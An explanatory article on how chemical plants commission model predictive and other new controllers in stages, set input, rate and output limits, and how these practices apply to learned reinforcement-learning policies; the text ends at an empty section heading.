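# How Process Plants Introduce New Automatic Controllers, and Which of Their Rules Suit Learned AI Policies

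## The layers of control in a chemical plant

Process control is the branch of engineering that keeps the temperatures, pressures, levels, flows and compositions in an industrial plant where its operators want them. Refineries and chemical plants do most of this work automatically. When their engineers add a new automatic controller, they usually bring it into service in stages, limit what it can adjust, give the operators a way to switch it off, and keep an older way of running the unit to return to. They take these precautions because the new controller joins several layers of control that act on the same equipment at different speeds.

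A distillation column, which separates a mixture by boiling point, shows the structure well. Vapour rises through a tall vessel while liquid runs down over a stack of trays, and at each tray the lighter components pass into the vapour and the heavier ones into the liquid. *Implementation of MPC on a Deethanizer at Kårstø Gas Plant* (Aske, Strand and Skogestad, 2005) describes a 34-tray column that separates ethane from propane and butane at a Norwegian gas plant. At the bottom, steam heats a boiler called the reboiler. At the top, a condenser turns part of the vapour into liquid, which collects in a drum. Some of this liquid leaves as the ethane product, and the rest flows back down the column as reflux and washes propane out of the rising vapour. The gas that does not condense goes to the plant's steam boilers as fuel. The bottom product goes to a second column, the depropanizer.

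### Valves, sensors and regulatory controllers

The lowest layer consists of the sensors that measure the process and the valves that act on it. The next layer consists of the regulatory controllers, simple feedback loops that each hold one measurement at a chosen value, the setpoint, usually by moving one valve. They run in the distributed control system (DCS), the plant's main control computer, which also drives the operators' screens. The deethanizer has loops for the liquid levels in the drum and at the base of the column, the reflux flow, the steam pressure, the column pressure, and the temperature on the lowest tray. *The dos and don'ts of distillation column control* (Skogestad, 2006) recommends a similar arrangement of level loops plus a fast temperature loop for most columns.

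A manipulated variable is one that a controller is allowed to adjust, and a controlled variable is one that it is meant to hold at a value or within a range. These terms are relative to the layer. The tray temperature is the controlled variable of its own loop, and a controller in a higher layer can use that loop's setpoint as a manipulated variable.

Most regulatory controllers are PID controllers, after the proportional, integral and derivative terms in their formula. With e for the error (setpoint minus measurement) and u for the signal to the valve:

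u = u₀ + K × [ e + (1/Tᵢ) × (e accumulated over time) + T_d × (rate of change of e) ]

Suppose the tray is 0.2 degrees too cold. The proportional term immediately adds heat in proportion to the error. Alone, it would usually leave the tray slightly too cold, because the extra heat would disappear along with the error that produced it. The integral term supplies the remaining heat. It keeps growing as long as any error remains, so the loop can settle only at the setpoint. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and damps the swing, though many loops do without it. An engineer sets the tuning constants K, Tᵢ and T_d for each loop. The DCS repeats the calculation at intervals of less than a second to several seconds, according to *MPC*, a review of industrial practice by Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou.

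A PID controller needs no model of the plant, but it uses only one measurement, and the variables in a column affect one another. More reflux lowers the propane content of the ethane at the top and raises the ethane content of the propane at the bottom. A higher temperature setpoint has the opposite effects. Before the Kårstø engineers added another control layer, operators had to balance the two settings by hand, adjusting both several times a shift as the feed changed.

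### Model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) took over that job. An MPC is a supervisory controller that uses a model of the plant to decide how to adjust many variables at once. It is the main form of what the industry calls advanced process control. Shell Oil and the French firm ADERSA independently developed the first versions in the 1970s. An MPC runs once every 30 seconds to 2 minutes and usually adjusts the setpoints of PID loops, but it can also move a valve directly.

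At each run, a model predictive controller predicts the outputs, optimises its planned moves and applies only the first, then repeats the process at the next run. The prediction commonly uses a step-response model, a list of numbers that records how an output responds over time to a one-unit change in an input. The textbook chapter *Model Predictive Control* (Seborg and colleagues, 2011) works through a process that starts to respond after three minutes and settles five units higher. Sampled every minute, its coefficients start at 0, 0, 0, 0.32 and 0.62, and reach 1.86 after ten minutes, 3.39 after twenty and 4.97 after eighty. The predicted output is the value that past moves would produce on their own, plus each new move multiplied by the coefficient for the time since that move.

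The simplest predictive controller makes one move, sized so that the output will reach its target J steps ahead:

move = (target − output predicted without any new move) / (coefficient for step J)

If the predicted shortfall is 1.86 and J is ten minutes, the move is one unit. With J at twenty minutes, the same shortfall calls for only 0.55 of a unit, a gentler move and a slower correction. Industrial versions plan a series of moves for several inputs together and must respect limits, so they solve a small optimisation problem at each run. Strand and Sagli (2003), in *MPC in Statoil*, give the form that the Norwegian oil company used at Kårstø and elsewhere. In plain symbols, the controller looks for the moves that make this sum as small as possible:

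J = Σ q(y − y_target)² + Σ r(u − u_ideal)² + Σ p(Δu)²

J is now the total penalty, y stands for the controlled variables, u for the inputs and Δu for the change in an input from one run to the next. The first term penalises distance from target, the second distance from the input values that the engineers would prefer if nothing else mattered, and the third large moves. The weights q, r and p set the relative importance of these aims. The inputs, the size of each move and the controlled variables all have upper and lower limits.

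The controller plans a whole series of moves but sends only the first to the plant. Seborg and colleagues explain that a fresh measurement will be available at the next run, so a controller that carried out the full plan would be acting on old information. To use the new measurement, the controller usually adds the difference between the measured and predicted output to every future prediction. This corrects for a steady error in the model without identifying its cause.

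On the deethanizer, the MPC moves the reflux flow and temperature setpoints to try to hold the impurity in each product at 1.2 mol%. It also monitors the output of the column pressure controller. Up to 65% output, that controller sends gas to the boilers as fuel, and above 65% it opens the valve to the flare, which burns the gas off. The MPC therefore has an upper limit of 60% on this output, and it relaxes the purity targets before it relaxes that limit. The gas chromatographs that measure the purities report only every ten minutes, which is too slow for control, and are sometimes out of service, so the engineers fitted formulas that estimate each purity from two column temperatures.

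With the MPC running, the standard deviation of the impurity fell by 46% at the top and 56% at the bottom, and flaring became 20–40% less frequent. This was a before-and-after comparison on one column, so differences in the feed may explain part of the change. Steam use per unit of feed fell by only 2% because nobody had yet relaxed the purity targets, although there was room for another 1 to 1.5 mol% of impurity. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) explains that steadier control pays mainly because it lets a plant move its setpoints closer to a limit without crossing it. A plant with a successful new controller therefore tends to end up running with less margin than before.

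Plants can also coordinate loops without MPC. In *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, Skogestad (2026) builds comparable schemes from PID controllers and selectors, which pass on the larger or smaller of several signals. In one example, an operator chooses the opening of a feed valve, a pressure controller calculates the opening that would keep the well above 170 bar, and a selector sends the valve the smaller of the two. Skogestad calls this automatic takeover an "override", a word that operators also use for switching a controller off by hand. According to the teaching slides *Supervisory control*, refineries and petrochemical plants use MPC, but it is in general much less common than people expected when its use began to grow quickly around 1990, and manual control remains common.

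Planning is the layer above the MPC and works over hours to days. Planners decide what to produce and how much, and they deal with problems such as a late shipment or a product tank that is filling up. They mostly send their decisions as instructions to the operator, who turns them into targets and limits for the MPC. Some plants have a real-time optimiser that sends targets to the MPC automatically.

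### Alarms, interlocks and the safety instrumented system

Separate systems deal with failures of this hierarchy. An alarm alerts the operator that a measurement has left its normal range and that someone needs to act. An interlock is automatic logic that blocks or forces an action when a measurement crosses a fixed value. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, distinguishes protective interlocks from trips in its guidance on control systems. A protective interlock prevents an operator or a controller from taking an action that could start a hazard, and it releases by itself once the condition has passed. A trip brings the equipment to a safe state after the process has gone beyond a safe limit, and it normally stays in force until someone resets it. Plant staff often call both of them interlocks.

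The most critical of these functions belong to the safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that brings the process to a safe state whatever the controllers do. On a column it might cut off the steam when the pressure gets too high. Engineers keep it separate because if it shared a pressure sensor with the controller, a fault in that sensor could make the controller let the pressure rise too high and also prevent the safety system from detecting it.

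HSE gives figures for how far a plant may rely on each kind of protection. It assumes that an operator responding to an alarm will fail one time in ten, or one in a hundred if the design and training are exceptionally careful. A plant may not claim that an ordinary control system has fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every eleven years. HSE also requires the designers of the protection to account for these failures, because each one places a demand on the safety system. Suppose a trip fails on one demand in a hundred. If the controllers cause a demand every eleven years, controller and trip will fail together about once in 1,100 years. If a new controller pushes the pressure to the trip point once a year, that interval falls to 100 years, even though the safety system hasn't changed.

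### Where a learned policy can sit

In control theory, a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state of the process. Engineers write or derive the policies of the controllers described so far. A learned policy comes from training, often by reinforcement learning. In this method, an algorithm tries actions on a process or a simulation of it, records the penalty that follows each one, and adjusts the policy until the expected total penalty is low. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, illustrate this with a vessel whose state is a temperature and a concentration. At medium temperature, choosing high coolant flow leads to a low temperature nine times in ten and otherwise leaves the state unchanged. From many such trials, the algorithm learns which action works best in each state.

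An MPC solves an optimisation problem at every run, with the limits written into the problem. A learned policy does most of its computation before it reaches the plant, where it only has to turn measurements into actions. This makes it fast, and it can suit processes that are hard to model, but limits and guarantees need separate attention. Bloor and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself ensure that a loop will be stable or will settle exactly at its setpoint. They add that the usual constrained learning methods satisfy constraints on average, which is typically not enough for engineering systems.

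Such a policy can enter the hierarchy at different levels. It can propose setpoints to an operator, who decides whether to enter them. It can write setpoints itself, either to the PID loops, as an MPC does, or to an MPC below it. Bloor and colleagues describe a design of the second kind, in which a learned policy sets an economic schedule and an MPC keeps the process within its constraints. The policy can also move valves directly, in place of a PID controller. At lower levels, there are fewer layers between a bad action and the process, and people have less time to notice the action.

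Official advice favours placing AI in the upper layers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other government bodies, advises plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and delay. It also says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Delay matters most at the valves, where a loop may need an answer within a second, and much less at the MPC layer, where runs may be a minute apart. Older HSE guidance, written when parts of the main functional safety standard were still in draft, already classed direct process control by a learning system as novel and called for an adequate assessment of its risks.

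### Why any new controller is a risk

Every danger of a new learned policy also exists with other new controllers. One is that engineers test the plant while it is running. At Kårstø, they spent two days stepping the reflux and the temperature setpoint up and down to build the model. The feed to that column can fall by half in under 15 minutes when one of the two upstream units goes out of service. Qin and Badgwell report that larger tests run around the clock for 5 to 15 days, with engineers watching and operators free to step in if the process nears a critical state.

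The model from such a test is imperfect. The first Kårstø model implied that more feed would make the ethane purer, but data with more variation in the feed showed the opposite. A controller using the first model would have corrected for feed changes in the wrong direction until later measurements revealed the error. Darby and colleagues warn that tuning cannot compensate for a poor model, and Seborg and colleagues note that inaccurate predictions can make matters worse.

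The new controller also acts through equipment that others depend on. When a valve reaches fully open or fully closed, its PID loop loses control of its own measurement, and the MPC's model becomes wrong for every other variable that depends on that loop. The controller depends on this equipment in turn, so a technician who substantially retunes a PID loop may make the MPC's model obsolete. The effects can also reach other units. Aske and colleagues set a tighter limit on ethane in the bottom product than the product specification required, because too much ethane causes trouble in the condenser of the neighboring depropanizer.

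## Commissioning a new controller in stages

Engineers limit these risks through staged commissioning, which gives a new controller authority in steps. Each step has to produce evidence about the plant or the controller before the next one begins. The controller first reads measurements and makes predictions. It then calculates moves without carrying them out, later adjusts one or two setpoints, and finally runs with all its manipulated variables switched on. Much of the work happens before the first step, on the valves, the sensors and the model.

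Darby and colleagues divide a typical MPC project into four phases: a pretest with a preliminary design, plant testing, development of the model and controller, and commissioning with operator training. Testing the plant and fitting a model to the results often take more than half the project's time. Seborg and colleagues split the same work into eight steps, and Strand and Sagli count the plant test as the start of commissioning, but all three accounts put the work in nearly the same order.

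### Repairs and the pretest

The new controller will act through the existing PID loops, so engineers check those first. In a "bump test", they make a small step change in each manipulated variable and watch how the valve and the measurements respond. Greg McMillan, a retired control engineer, recalls in the trade column *Model Predictive Control – Past, Present and Future* that his teams often found valves that did not move for any step smaller than 5%. A full test on such a valve would give a false model, because the engineer would record a step in the signal, see no change in the flow, and conclude that the valve has little effect. Darby and colleagues want a valve repaired if it sticks by more than about 2%.

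The bump tests also give first estimates of the gain and settling time for every pair of input and output. The gain is the eventual change in the output per unit of change in the input, and the settling time is how long the output takes to complete that change. Engineers need both to plan the full test. Seborg and colleagues also advise recording how well the existing controls perform, so that engineers can later compare the new controller with them.

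The plant has to resolve the faults found in the pretest before the full test can start. Deciding whether to proceed therefore takes fairly little judgment at this stage, though it takes more later.

### Testing the plant

In the full test, engineers move each input repeatedly and record what the outputs do. If a step is too small, its effect disappears in the noise. If it is too large, it can push a product off specification. Seborg and colleagues estimate the upper limit like this:

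largest step = (largest tolerable change in the output) / (estimated gain)

Suppose a tray temperature is allowed to rise by at most 2 degrees, and each extra tonne per hour of steam raises it by 4. The step in steam flow should then be at most half a tonne per hour. The formula covers only the final temperature, which the tray may overshoot before settling. McMillan wanted the step to be at least five times the valve's dead band (the range of signal over which the valve does not move) and the response to be at least five times the measurement noise.

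Operators help set these numbers. Imubit's *A world without step testing* describes an engineer who asks for a 5-degree rise in a column's overhead temperature. The operator objects that this would cut the reflux, endanger the product specification and perhaps dry out a tray and burn out its pump. The engineer offers 3 degrees, the operations supervisor steps in, and they settle on 2. Imubit sells a controller that does not need step tests, so it has an interest in making them look tedious. But McMillan also found that the first opinion in the control room tends to be conservative. He advises engineers to check the trend charts to see how far operators normally move the variable, and to use that to support their case.

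Some MPC vendors recommend a total test time of

test time = 6 × (number of inputs + number of measured disturbances) × longest settling time

Engineers hold some steps for the full settling time and others for as little as an eighth of that time. Qin and Badgwell add that nobody may retune a PID loop during the test.

Traditionally, engineers move one input at a time, which makes it easier to spot an upset in the data and to keep the outputs within limits. Automatic test programs can now move several inputs at once in random-looking sequences, which shortens the test and can reveal combined effects that single steps miss. Statoil used these sequences extensively, but went back to single steps where a process was too sensitive. Strand and Sagli found that single steps also let the engineers understand each response and trace faults during the test.

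Deciding when to end the test is harder. In McMillan's column, Mark Darby leaves this to the control engineer. Qin and Badgwell reported in 2003 that no tool could determine whether the data were adequate, and that plants therefore generally tested for too long.

A later project at Saudi Aramco's Ras Tanura refinery shows one way to shorten the test. *Towards a Low Cost and High Performance MPC* (Zhu and Patwardhan, 2012) describes a crude oil unit whose controller had 18 manipulated variables, 6 measured disturbances and 35 controlled variables. The unit's settling time was two hours, so the vendors' formula gives a test of 12 days, and the refinery expected a conventional test to last two to three weeks. Instead, a program moved all the inputs at once while the old MPC kept the unit within its limits. Every day the engineers fitted new models, and the software graded each one from A to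 D by comparing its margin of error with the size of the effect it modelled. The share of models with an A or B rose from 26% on the first day to 38%, 49% and then 51%. The engineers stopped after about four and a half days, when the models for the most important pairs of variables were accurate enough. They never obtained some of the other models, possibly because of fouling in the equipment.

Some vendors would rather drop the test. Greg White of Imubit argues that two weeks of data can hardly represent the changes of feed and the fouling that occur over the roughly five years between major shutdowns. As the trade magazine PTQ (2025) describes, Imubit instead builds a neural-network simulator from years of plant records and trains the controller in it. Darby and colleagues, discussing estimates of product quality, point out two problems with plant records: inputs typically move too little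 in normal operation, and feedback affects the data. For example, if operators raise the reflux whenever purity drops, the records will show high reflux together with low purity, even though raising the reflux improves purity. Years of records cover more conditions than a test, but a model fitted to them still needs to be checked against the plant's response to deliberate input changes.

### Building the model and simulating the controller

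Before fitting a model, engineers remove data from periods when a pump tripped, a valve reached its limit or an operator put a loop in manual. They then check the fitted model against what they know of the process. A gain with the wrong sign is easy to spot. Small errors in several gains are harder to notice, but together they can make the model imply that two inputs can adjust two outputs independently when in the real plant they cannot. Darby and colleagues warn that the optimiser may act on this error and make large moves for no benefit.

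A good fit to the data is therefore not enough. *Retrofitting centralized air compressor stations with end-use-aware predictive set-pressure control* (2026) compared models fitted to plant data with and without constraints from physics, and only the constrained models were usable in its controller. At Statoil, the application engineer went through the model by hand and removed effects too weak to be useful. The engineer sometimes also left out a clear effect because operators would not accept the resulting moves or because using it made the process less stable.

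The next stage is to run the controller on a simulated plant. Engineers change setpoints, add disturbances and push outputs past their limits. According to Qin and Badgwell, engineers then alter the simulated plant's gains to see how much model error the controller can tolerate. Statoil's software could turn a controller's configuration file into a simulation in about a minute, and engineers did most of the tuning in simulation. Darby notes in the column that a simulation can also expose a wrong gain, for example when an input settles in the wrong direction.

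However, the simulated plant is usually the same model that the controller uses for its predictions, so the simulation won't reveal a mistake in that model. Varying the gains helps, but only with errors the engineers think to try. Qin and Badgwell concede that even thorough simulation usually cannot cover every scenario.

A separately built simulator gives stronger evidence. The compressor project used one that agreed with plant measurements to within 5–8 kPa, then checked that the real control hardware could finish its calculations in time. It left closed-loop plant trials for a fourth stage because only they could confirm the remaining points. Simulators can also be used in earlier stages. *A simulation- and model-based approach to PI control pairing and tuning* (2026) applies steps of 0.5% and 1% to a simulated cement plant to tune its basic loops. Learned controllers depend on simulation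 even more. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) reports that the method behind a learned controller on an ENEOS distillation column needed about 30 learning iterations to control such processes stably in simulation.

### Prediction mode and advisory mode

In prediction mode, the controller runs on live data but has no effect on the plant. Seborg and colleagues describe two checks. Engineers first compare the controller's predictions with the measurements while the existing system continues to run the process. Once they judge the predictions satisfactory, they check whether the moves the controller calculates are reasonable. They send the moves to the PID loops as setpoints only after this second check. The procedures that Qin and Badgwell collected from MPC vendors contain the same step. None of these descriptions includes a numerical threshold for "satisfactory" or a duration for the stage.

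Prediction mode is good at exposing swapped signals, wrong units and gross errors in the model, but engineers can easily read too much into a close match. Since each run corrects for the latest error, the forecast for the next minute will look good even if the model is poor. Engineers learn more from forecasts made an hour earlier. The match also depends on what happened in that hour. For example, a close match is no evidence about the reflux model if no one moved the reflux.

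The calculated moves have a similar limitation. Since no one carries them out, the deviation that prompted a move remains, and the controller may calculate much the same move again a minute later. An engineer can judge whether the move's size and direction are sensible, but cannot see what the controller would do after the move was made.

In advisory mode, the controller proposes moves and an operator decides whether to enter them. Unlike in prediction mode, the plant then responds to moves the controller chose. But operators will enter only the proposals they find sensible, so the strange ones go untested. An MPC may also adjust half a dozen setpoints every minute, and nobody could enter these by hand for a whole shift. This may be why the MPC procedures discussed here do not include an advisory stage. Advisory mode suits slower decisions, such as setting a new target every few hours.

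*Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) uses "advisor mode" for a weaker test, in which the controller processes stored data from 16 production batches and recommends moves. When the moisture of the product fell, the controller recommended larger and more abrupt increases in water than the plant had made. The paper compares the recorded quality with the quality that the controller predicted for its own moves. That comparison assumes that the model is right, which a trial ought to test.

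### Closing the loops

When engineers close a loop, the controller's moves begin to reach the plant. Statoil's engineers closed the loops gradually until the whole controller performed satisfactorily. If engineers switch on one manipulated variable and leave the rest to the operators, a bad response is easy to trace and affects less of the plant. Engineers also commonly keep the controller's limits narrow during this time.

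In Statoil's software, an operator could switch variables on and change setpoints and limits, but only an application manager could change the tuning. The software could also sort variables into up to eight groups. If a variable critical to a group failed or an operator switched it off, the controller suspended the whole group so that it would not keep adjusting the group's other variables using incomplete information.

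Darby and colleagues estimate that correcting the models takes up 50–70% of the commissioning effort. Engineers replace some models and adjust the gains of others. In the worst case, they have to revise the PID loops or repeat part of the plant test. A plant that treats commissioning as a formality will have no time for these corrections.

Operators also need preparation. Every move an MPC makes can depend on all the measurements, so even engineers can find its behavior hard to explain. Statoil preferred to train its operators twice, once before the plant test and again when the complete controller was running. It also recommended giving the project a full-time experienced operator who could then teach the others. At the American refiner Big West, senior operators checked the predictions of a learned controller's neural-network model before the controller went into service, according to PTQ.

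By 2003, Statoil had 26 MPC applications in closed loop, 20 of them on distillation columns. For a moderate-sized controller, two weeks was normally enough to get from the first plant test to a controller that ran well, with about one week spent on the test and model. Darby and colleagues give two to three weeks for commissioning alone, after the plant test. Statoil was faster partly because it deliberately kept its controllers small, averaging about six manipulated and seven controlled variables, while other companies often cover a whole processing unit with one controller. Statoil also had its own software and a permanent team that worked on most of the projects, so another company could not expect to match its pace on a first attempt.

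Once all the loops are closed, engineers watch the controller under as many combinations of limits and disturbances as they can, some of which occur only at certain times of year. Statoil always compared the result with the design, though not formally, and rarely calculated the profit afterwards. Strand and Sagli still report typical payback times of two to four months.

### Exit tests for a column with two inputs

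In most of these accounts, an engineer judges whether to move to the next stage. A plant can make that decision more explicit by writing an exit test for each stage, which states what evidence the stage must produce before it can end.

Consider the Wood-Berry model, a distillation column that Seborg and colleagues use as an example. The inputs are the reflux and steam flows, and the outputs are the percentages of the lighter component in the top and bottom products. In steady state, with flows in pounds per minute:

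change in top = 12.8 × reflux − 18.9 × steam

change in bottom = 6.6 × reflux − 19.4 × steam

If the operators will accept a change of one percentage point in either product, the steam step can be at most 1/19.4 = 0.052 and the reflux step 1/12.8 = 0.078. That reflux step moves the bottom product by only 0.51 points. A common rule requires a response six times the noise, so the bottom analyser's noise must stay below about 0.086 points. The slowest response settles in about 108 minutes, so the test takes 6 × 2 × 108 minutes, or nearly 22 hours.

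The gains also determine how accurate the model must be. To correct one product without disturbing the other, the controller relies on the difference between two products of gains:

D = 12.8 × 19.4 − 18.9 × 6.6 = 248.3 − 124.7 = 123.6

If D were zero, reflux and steam would change the two products in the same proportion, and no combination of them could correct one product alone. This would happen on the real column if the gains 12.8 and 19.4 were each 17% too high and the other two were each 17% too low. With slightly larger errors, D would change sign, and a controller trying to hold both products would push its inputs the wrong way. Limiting the error in each gain to 10% leaves some margin.

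The other thresholds below are illustrative, and a real plant would set its own.

| Stage | Exit test | Who agrees to proceed | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | Both valves respond to a 1% change in signal; noise of the bottom analyser is below 0.086 points | Control engineer and maintenance | Repair and repeat |
| Plant test | At least eight usable steps of each input; every gain is known to within 10% | Control engineer | Continue, or ask operations for larger steps |
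| Model | All gains have the expected sign; hour-ahead errors stay below 0.2 points on data not used for fitting | Control and process engineers | Retest the weak pair |
| Simulation | Both products return to target after a 10% feed change, in all 16 combinations of 10% gain errors | Control engineer | Retune, or return to the model |
| Prediction mode | Errors stay below 0.2 points through five feed changes and five operator moves of each input; the team can explain every large calculated move | Control engineer and operations supervisor | Stay in this mode, or return to the model |
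| One input at a time | After each of three feed changes, the product returns to within 0.2 points of target in two hours | Operations supervisor | Return to prediction mode |
| Both inputs | Both products vary less than in the pretest, at high and low feed, with an input at its limit, and on every shift | Operations supervisor | Return to one input |

The last stage needs its own test even if each input has passed alone, because the previous stage didn't test whether the controller correctly allows for the combined effect of both inputs. When the operator sets the steam, one extra unit of reflux raises the top figure by 12.8 points. When the controller also uses steam to hold the bottom product steady, it adds steam to offset the extra reflux, and the net rise in the top figure is only 6.4 points.

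A waiting period, by contrast, ends on a date. If the plant kept the controller in prediction mode for 14 days, the feed might stay steady and no one might touch the reflux. The errors would be small, and the engineers would learn little. The exit test in the table would keep the controller in prediction mode until the feed changes and operator moves had taken place. If they took too long to occur naturally, the engineers could ask the operators to make them.

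A longer run still takes in more shifts and more weather, so it makes sense to combine a minimum period with an exit test. *BALLAST* (2026), a proposal for security software that keeps altering a control system to frustrate attackers, does something like this. The software would only observe for the first 14 days, and could proceed once its tracking error had stayed below 0.1 for seven days in a row. It would then make changes under tighter limits for another 14 days, and would pass after 5,000 cycles without a violation. The second test is better because it counts occasions on which something could have gone wrong, whereas seven quiet days could satisfy the first. At the fastest rate allowed, one change every 240 seconds, 5,000 cycles take 13.9 days, so if the software worked even slightly slower, the count would take longer than 14 days.

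Statoil's programme normally took two weeks, but the engineers stopped when they were satisfied with the controller. The published account does not give their criteria, so here too the duration alone reveals little about the programme.

### Monitoring and retuning after commissioning

Even a carefully commissioned controller will meet conditions that its trials did not include. Strand and Sagli report that Statoil's controllers entered unforeseen operating regimes, and that engineers then had to add variables or retune the controllers considerably. The formulas that estimate product quality also needed regular checks, and more frequent recalibration in the first year than later.

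They estimate that an engineer spends about 20% of the year maintaining ten medium-sized controllers, or roughly one working week on each. With proper maintenance, the controllers achieved service factors of 98–99%, but service factor measures only how much of the time operators leave a controller switched on. Darby and colleagues describe success across the industry as uneven, and warn that an MPC can end up permanently switched off if problems aren't corrected.

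When a controller's performance declines, the cause often lies outside the controller. A valve may begin to stick and make its PID loop oscillate, or a change to the plant's equipment may make part of the model inaccurate. *A Vision for MPC Performance Maintenance* (Jimoh, 2013) works through eight cases, which include degraded sensors, badly chosen limits, poor tuning and a mismatch between model and plant. Engineers need to identify the cause, because a new plant test will not fix a sticking valve.

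Zhu and Patwardhan propose monitoring four things: which variables are switched off, whether any variables oscillate, how much each controlled variable fluctuates compared with the weeks after commissioning, and how accurate the model still is. They suggest an alarm when a controlled variable's standard deviation reaches two, three or five times its original value, depending on the application. To check the model, they add small sine waves at three frequencies to a setpoint and compare the plant's response with the model's. In a simulation, this increased the output's variation by 22%, compared with their figure of 200% for a normal plant test. The method correctly detected a large model error, but it used 20,000 samples, which would take two weeks to collect at one per minute. Checking a whole plant this way also takes computing power, and *In-Situ Model Validation for Continuous Processes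 Using In-Network Computing* (2025) discusses moving some of the monitoring onto programmable network equipment near the process.

White writes that plants would ideally rebuild their controllers after every major shutdown, but they rarely do because companies expect little return from it. The Ras Tanura refinery ran the new test after its controller had been in service for almost five years and changes to the unit had made the controller's model inaccurate. The engineers reviewed the new models thoroughly before loading them into the controller.

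## Limits on what the new controller may move

Plants give a new controller authority in stages during commissioning. They also limit how much authority it has, both during the trials and for the rest of its service.

An input limit bounds a manipulated variable, such as a steam valve that has to stay between 40% and 60% open. A rate limit bounds how far the controller can move that variable in one run or one minute. An output limit bounds a controlled variable, such as a temperature that should stay below 80 °C. The controller sets its inputs directly but can only influence its outputs, so it has to predict its outputs to keep them within their limits.

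Limits also differ in strictness. A controller's calculation must stay within hard limits but may exceed soft ones at a penalty, which typically grows with the square of the excess. All the MPC products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed let engineers set hard limits on inputs and on how fast those inputs change. Engineers generally set these limits to keep the PID loops beneath the MPC in a range where they can still control, and to prevent abrupt moves in a single run.

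The controller's limits restrict only its own moves, so they do nothing when an operator opens the valve too far by hand. Alarms and interlocks, by contrast, respond to the measurement, whatever caused it to change. The controller's limit needs to be closest to the normal operating value, followed by the alarm and then the interlock's trip point. If a vessel normally runs at 76 °C, the limit might be 80 °C, the alarm 84 °C and the trip 90 °C. The gaps let the controller overshoot its limit slightly without setting off the alarm, and give the operator time to act before the trip.

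A software error in the controller could also stop its internal limits from working. To guard against this, engineers can repeat the input and rate limits in the DCS, which then rejects any setpoint outside them. Strand and Sagli include safeguards on communication between the controller and the DCS in their list of project preparations.

### Which limit gives way

Sometimes a controller cannot respect all its limits at once. Statoil's software settles such conflicts in a fixed order:

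1. Rate limits on the inputs.
2. High and low limits on the inputs.
3. Hard limits on the outputs, which Statoil's engineers hardly ever used.
4. Output setpoints, soft output limits and preferred input values, each with a rank from 1 to 99.

Rate limits take priority over input limits because the two can conflict when someone changes a limit. Suppose a valve is 58% open and an operator lowers its upper limit to 50%. To obey the new limit immediately, the controller would have to close the valve by 8 percentage points in one move, which could upset the column. With a rate limit of 0.5 percentage points per minute, the controller takes 16 minutes to bring the valve down to 50%, and the valve stays above its input limit until then.

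Input limits come before output limits because the controller can always keep its inputs within sensible limits. It cannot always keep a temperature within limits, since a large disturbance may need more cooling than the plant has. If the temperature limit were hard, the optimisation problem would then have no solution, and the controller would have no move to send. Qin and Badgwell add that hard output limits can make a loop unstable if the output first moves the wrong way. In a boiler, for example, cold feedwater can briefly lower the water level before raising it. A controller that must correct the level at once may respond to the dip with ever larger moves.

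Ranks determine which limit gives way when the controller can't meet them all. For example, one output limit might require a steam valve to stay below 50% while another requires it to stay above 54%. If both are soft, with equal penalties and gains, the controller settles at 52% and breaks both. If the first limit ranks higher, Statoil's software finds the best result for that limit, then gets as close as it can to meeting the other without worsening that result. It holds the valve at 50% and breaks only the second limit. Weights matter only between aims of the same rank.

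An output limit in an MPC is therefore heavily weighted but not absolute. The controller will let the temperature pass 80 °C rather than move a valve too fast or too far, so the plant still needs the alarm and the trip.

### How far a faulty controller can go

Engineers can use the rate limit to estimate how much harm a faulty controller could do before someone stops it. Suppose it can move a steam valve by at most 0.5% of its travel per minute, ten minutes pass before anyone reacts, and each percent of travel eventually changes a temperature by 2 °C:

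largest move = 0.5% per minute × 10 minutes = 5%

eventual effect = 5% × 2 °C per percent = 10 °C

An input limit can reduce this further. If the valve starts 3% from its limit, the effect is at most 6 °C, however long people take to react.

The calculation assumes that the gain stays the same over the whole move, that nothing else disturbs the temperature, and that the rate limit applies to the valve itself. If the controller moves the setpoint of a PID loop instead, a small change in setpoint may make that loop move the valve much faster. The process must also settle at a new value, or there is no fixed eventual effect to calculate. For example, a tank's level keeps rising for as long as more liquid enters than leaves, and a reaction that gives off heat can speed up as it gets hotter.

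The reaction time is easy to underestimate. Suppose the temperature responds with a time constant of 20 minutes, so it completes 63% of its response to a step change in that time. After ten minutes of steady valve movement, it will have risen by only about 2 °C, but the rise will still reach 10 °C if the operator stops the valve then. An alarm set 3 °C above normal would not sound until about the twelfth minute. If the operator then took ten minutes to react, the valve would have moved 11% and the temperature would eventually rise by 22 °C. The ten minutes must therefore count from the start of the fault.

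Engineers can use the same calculation to choose the limits. If the plant can tolerate 4 °C, the rate limit has to be 0.2% per minute. But a controller that is working properly would then need 25 minutes to make a 5% correction, and the feed to the Kårstø deethanizer can halve in less than 15 minutes. A limit of 2% on the total movement in either direction also caps the effect at 4 °C and lets the controller make small corrections quickly. However, once the controller has moved the full 2%, it can do nothing more about a large disturbance, and an operator has to take over.

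### Starting with narrow limits

Engineers commonly set narrow limits when they first close a loop, so that a fault can have only a small effect. In the example above, a range of 1% either side of the current valve position limits the effect to 2 °C. Once the controller has handled several disturbances well, the engineers might widen the range to 3% and later to its full design value.

Strand and Sagli give no rule for widening limits. One reasonable test is to review the times a limit stopped the controller, and compare the move it would have made with what the operators did and how the process responded. If the blocked moves would have helped, that supports widening the limits. A trial in which the controller never reached its limits gives no evidence about how it would behave with wider ones.

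Narrow limits also change the behaviour that engineers are trying to assess. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from a paper machine, where two steam pressures control the moisture of the paper at two points. After a disturbance, one pressure reaches its upper limit. Two separate loops would return the first moisture to its setpoint and leave the second too high. The MPC instead lets the first moisture fall below its setpoint to bring the second closer to target. An operator used to separate loops may think the controller has overreacted. Inputs reach their limits more often in a trial with narrow limits, so engineers can expect to see more of these trade-offs than in normal service.

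### Pinched limits

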